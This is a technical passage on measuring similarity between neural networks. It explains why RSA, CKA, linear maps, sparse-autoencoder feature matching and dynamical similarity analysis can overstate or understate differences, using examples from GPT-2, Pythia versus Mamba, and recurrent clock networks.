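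A score from one experiment may not mean the same thing in another. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its identification of parts of speech and got a score of 0.48, higher than the average between two sorting programs. The score was higher still for predicting closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they interpret as a sign that GPT-2 predicts these tokens in a similar way to how it identifies parts of speech. The higher scores are useful evidence for this when compared with 0.48, but 0.48 means little by itself.

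### The cost of comparing linearly

Suppose two networks run the same algorithm on the earlier clock task. Both store $x+y$ as a point on a circle and then add $z$, but one uses 30 degrees for each hour and the other uses 150. Over twelve hours, the point goes around the circle once in the first network and five times in the second, so its coordinates are waves with different frequencies. These waves are uncorrelated when all twelve hours are equally common, so no linear map from one circle to the other explains any of the variance. If the networks' variants kept the same two encodings, Congruity would be 0.

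The difference can also depend on which network is used to predict the other. If a third network stores the hour as twelve switches, a linear map can predict either circle perfectly from the switches. But a linear map from either circle to the switches can explain only two of the switches' eleven independent directions of variation, or 18% of their variance.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that linear similarity may not suit activations with a complicated shape. Their mathematical guarantees also weaken when an algorithm has many dissimilar implementations, because two networks can share the algorithm and still have very different activations. They suggest a more flexible measure of similarity as an option, but it would need safeguards against matching everything.

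### Why similarity scores mislead in both directions

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares networks without fitting a map between them. It measures the distances between each network's activations for many pairs of inputs, then correlates the two sets of distances. A related measure, CKA, compares the activations' inner products instead. Rotating a network's activations changes neither measure, but both depend on how much of the variance each variable accounts for.

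Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that this variance can be a poor guide to what a network computes. They trained an MLP on lists of 32 bits to output the value of one bit and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. It learned both tasks perfectly, but the single bit accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output. When they trained the network on the harder task, the sum, first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

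The network used both features, the single bit and the sum. By adding or subtracting one vector for each feature, Lampinen and colleagues could change all of the network's outputs for that feature without affecting the other. A smaller change was enough for the sum, the harder feature. But when they kept only the two principal components with the most variance, the network's outputs were still perfect for the single bit and at chance for the sum.

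A small calculation shows how much this can distort RSA. Suppose that two networks each encode two independent yes-or-no features along perpendicular directions, with 90% of the variance from one feature and 10% from the other. If the networks share the first feature but have unrelated second ones, their squared distances have a correlation of

$$\frac{9^2}{9^2+1^2}\approx0.99.$$

If they instead share both features but give them opposite shares of the variance, the correlation is

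$$\frac{9\times1+1\times9}{9^2+1^2}\approx0.22.$$

RSA would therefore score the networks that compute the same features much lower than the networks that compute different ones. Lampinen and colleagues found in practice that two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features.

Architecture can produce the same effect. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour accounted for the most variance in the representations of ordinary convolutional networks, while shape accounted for the most in ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers. Both kinds of network learned all three features, so a low RSA score between them could simply reflect this difference in variance.

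High scores can also hide differences. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra objective that grouped neurons by the digit they responded to most. Both versions were about 98.5% accurate. The table gives averages over 20 training runs, and its similarity scores compare networks with those trained without the extra objective.

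| | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity of how the neurons are organized | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The last similarity measure represents each neuron as a point defined by its responses to the images, and compares the shapes these points form. The grouped networks also relied on more separate sets of neurons for different digits. Bertram and colleagues conclude that RSA and CKA cannot show whether two networks have the same circuits.

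That is right, but different circuits can still implement the same algorithm. If two variables are rotated so that each neuron holds a mixture of them, the neurons are organized differently, but the network can still take the same steps. Accuracy on blurred images is better evidence of a difference that matters, because it measures what the networks do. The gap is small, though, and both versions do badly on such images. Organization scores are therefore useful for comparing implementations, but using them to compare algorithms would create a new source of false differences.

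### Transformers and Mambas

Comparing individual neurons is even harder when two architectures do not have corresponding neurons. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a Pythia transformer with Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. It broke down both models' activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set.

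For every feature in Pythia, they found the Mamba feature whose strength correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.681. To see how high the average could realistically be, they also compared Pythia with a copy trained from a different random start, which gave 0.725. Two autoencoders trained on the same model gave only 0.806. The average for random features was almost always below 0.196.

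Most of the gap between 0.681 and 1 therefore also appears between models with the same architecture. Without these comparisons, a researcher could mistake the effects of randomness in training for a difference between transformers and Mambas. The choice of units also mattered, since matching individual neurons gave an average of only 0.291.

A low correlation did not always mean that a feature was missing from the other model. Features with complex meanings tended to correlate less well, even when both models had a feature on the same theme, because the two features responded most strongly to different examples. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, and they warned that other methods for comparing models may report false differences for the same reason. Sparse autoencoders also assume that features are directions and may miss some features, so the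 high average correlation does not rule out real differences.

Wang and colleagues then used interventions to directly compare how the two models carry out one algorithm. If "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, both the transformer and Mamba tend to predict "B". In a transformer, one attention head adds information about the previous token at each position, and a second head uses this to find the earlier "A" and copy what followed it. In Mamba, the researchers replaced parts of the computation with the same parts from a run where "B" was a different token. Replacing the state in layer 17 of 24 had by far the largest effect on the prediction.

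That state combines "A" and "B" so that the model can retrieve "B" when "A" returns, much as a transformer does. However, Mamba writes the combination into its state one token after "B", and the researchers don't know why. The two models appear to share an algorithm at a coarse level but carry out one step at different positions. This is better evidence of a shared algorithm than the feature correlations, although Wang and colleagues did not measure how similar the two procedures are.

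### Comparing how states change

For recurrent networks, researchers can compare how the state changes from step to step instead of comparing the states themselves. One approach is to find fixed points, which are states that the network's update leaves unchanged. For example, a network that remembers a yes-or-no answer may have one stable fixed point for each answer, whatever directions it uses to encode the answers.

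*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many networks on three tasks. The geometry of their activations varied considerably with the architecture and the type of neuron, but the arrangement of their fixed points varied much less. This suggests that some of the differences in geometry came from encoding rather than from how the networks solved the tasks. Fixed points can be compared this way only between networks that have the same number of them, as the vast majority did on each task.

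Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require fixed points. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used it to compare networks that had learned different solutions to the same task. The method first estimates a matrix for each network that predicts the next state from the current one. For matrices $A_X$ and $A_Y$, the distance between the networks is

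$$d(A_X,A_Y)=\min_C\|A_X-CA_YC^{-1}\|_F,$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating one network's activations does not change the distance, but other changes of encoding can.

The clock networks show how this can go wrong. Suppose two recurrent networks both add one hour at each step, but one uses 30 degrees per hour and the other 150. Their matrices are rotations by 30 and 150 degrees, and the distance between them is $\sqrt6\approx2.45$. The largest possible distance between two rotations of a plane is 2.83, so the networks would count as very different. But if the first network added five hours at each step, it would also rotate by 150 degrees, and the distance would be zero even though the networks add different amounts.

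A more flexible comparison would fix only the first error. *Beyond DSA* (2026) compares systems by conjugacy. In the general form, two systems are conjugate if a reversible change of coordinates turns each step of one into the corresponding step of the other. The two networks that add one hour are conjugate on their twelve states, because multiplying the first network's angles by five gives the second's. But a network that adds five hours at each step is conjugate to both, since it also visits all twelve hours before returning to the start. To distinguish it from them, a researcher has to check which hour each state represents, for example by copying a state into another run and seeing which answer the network gives.
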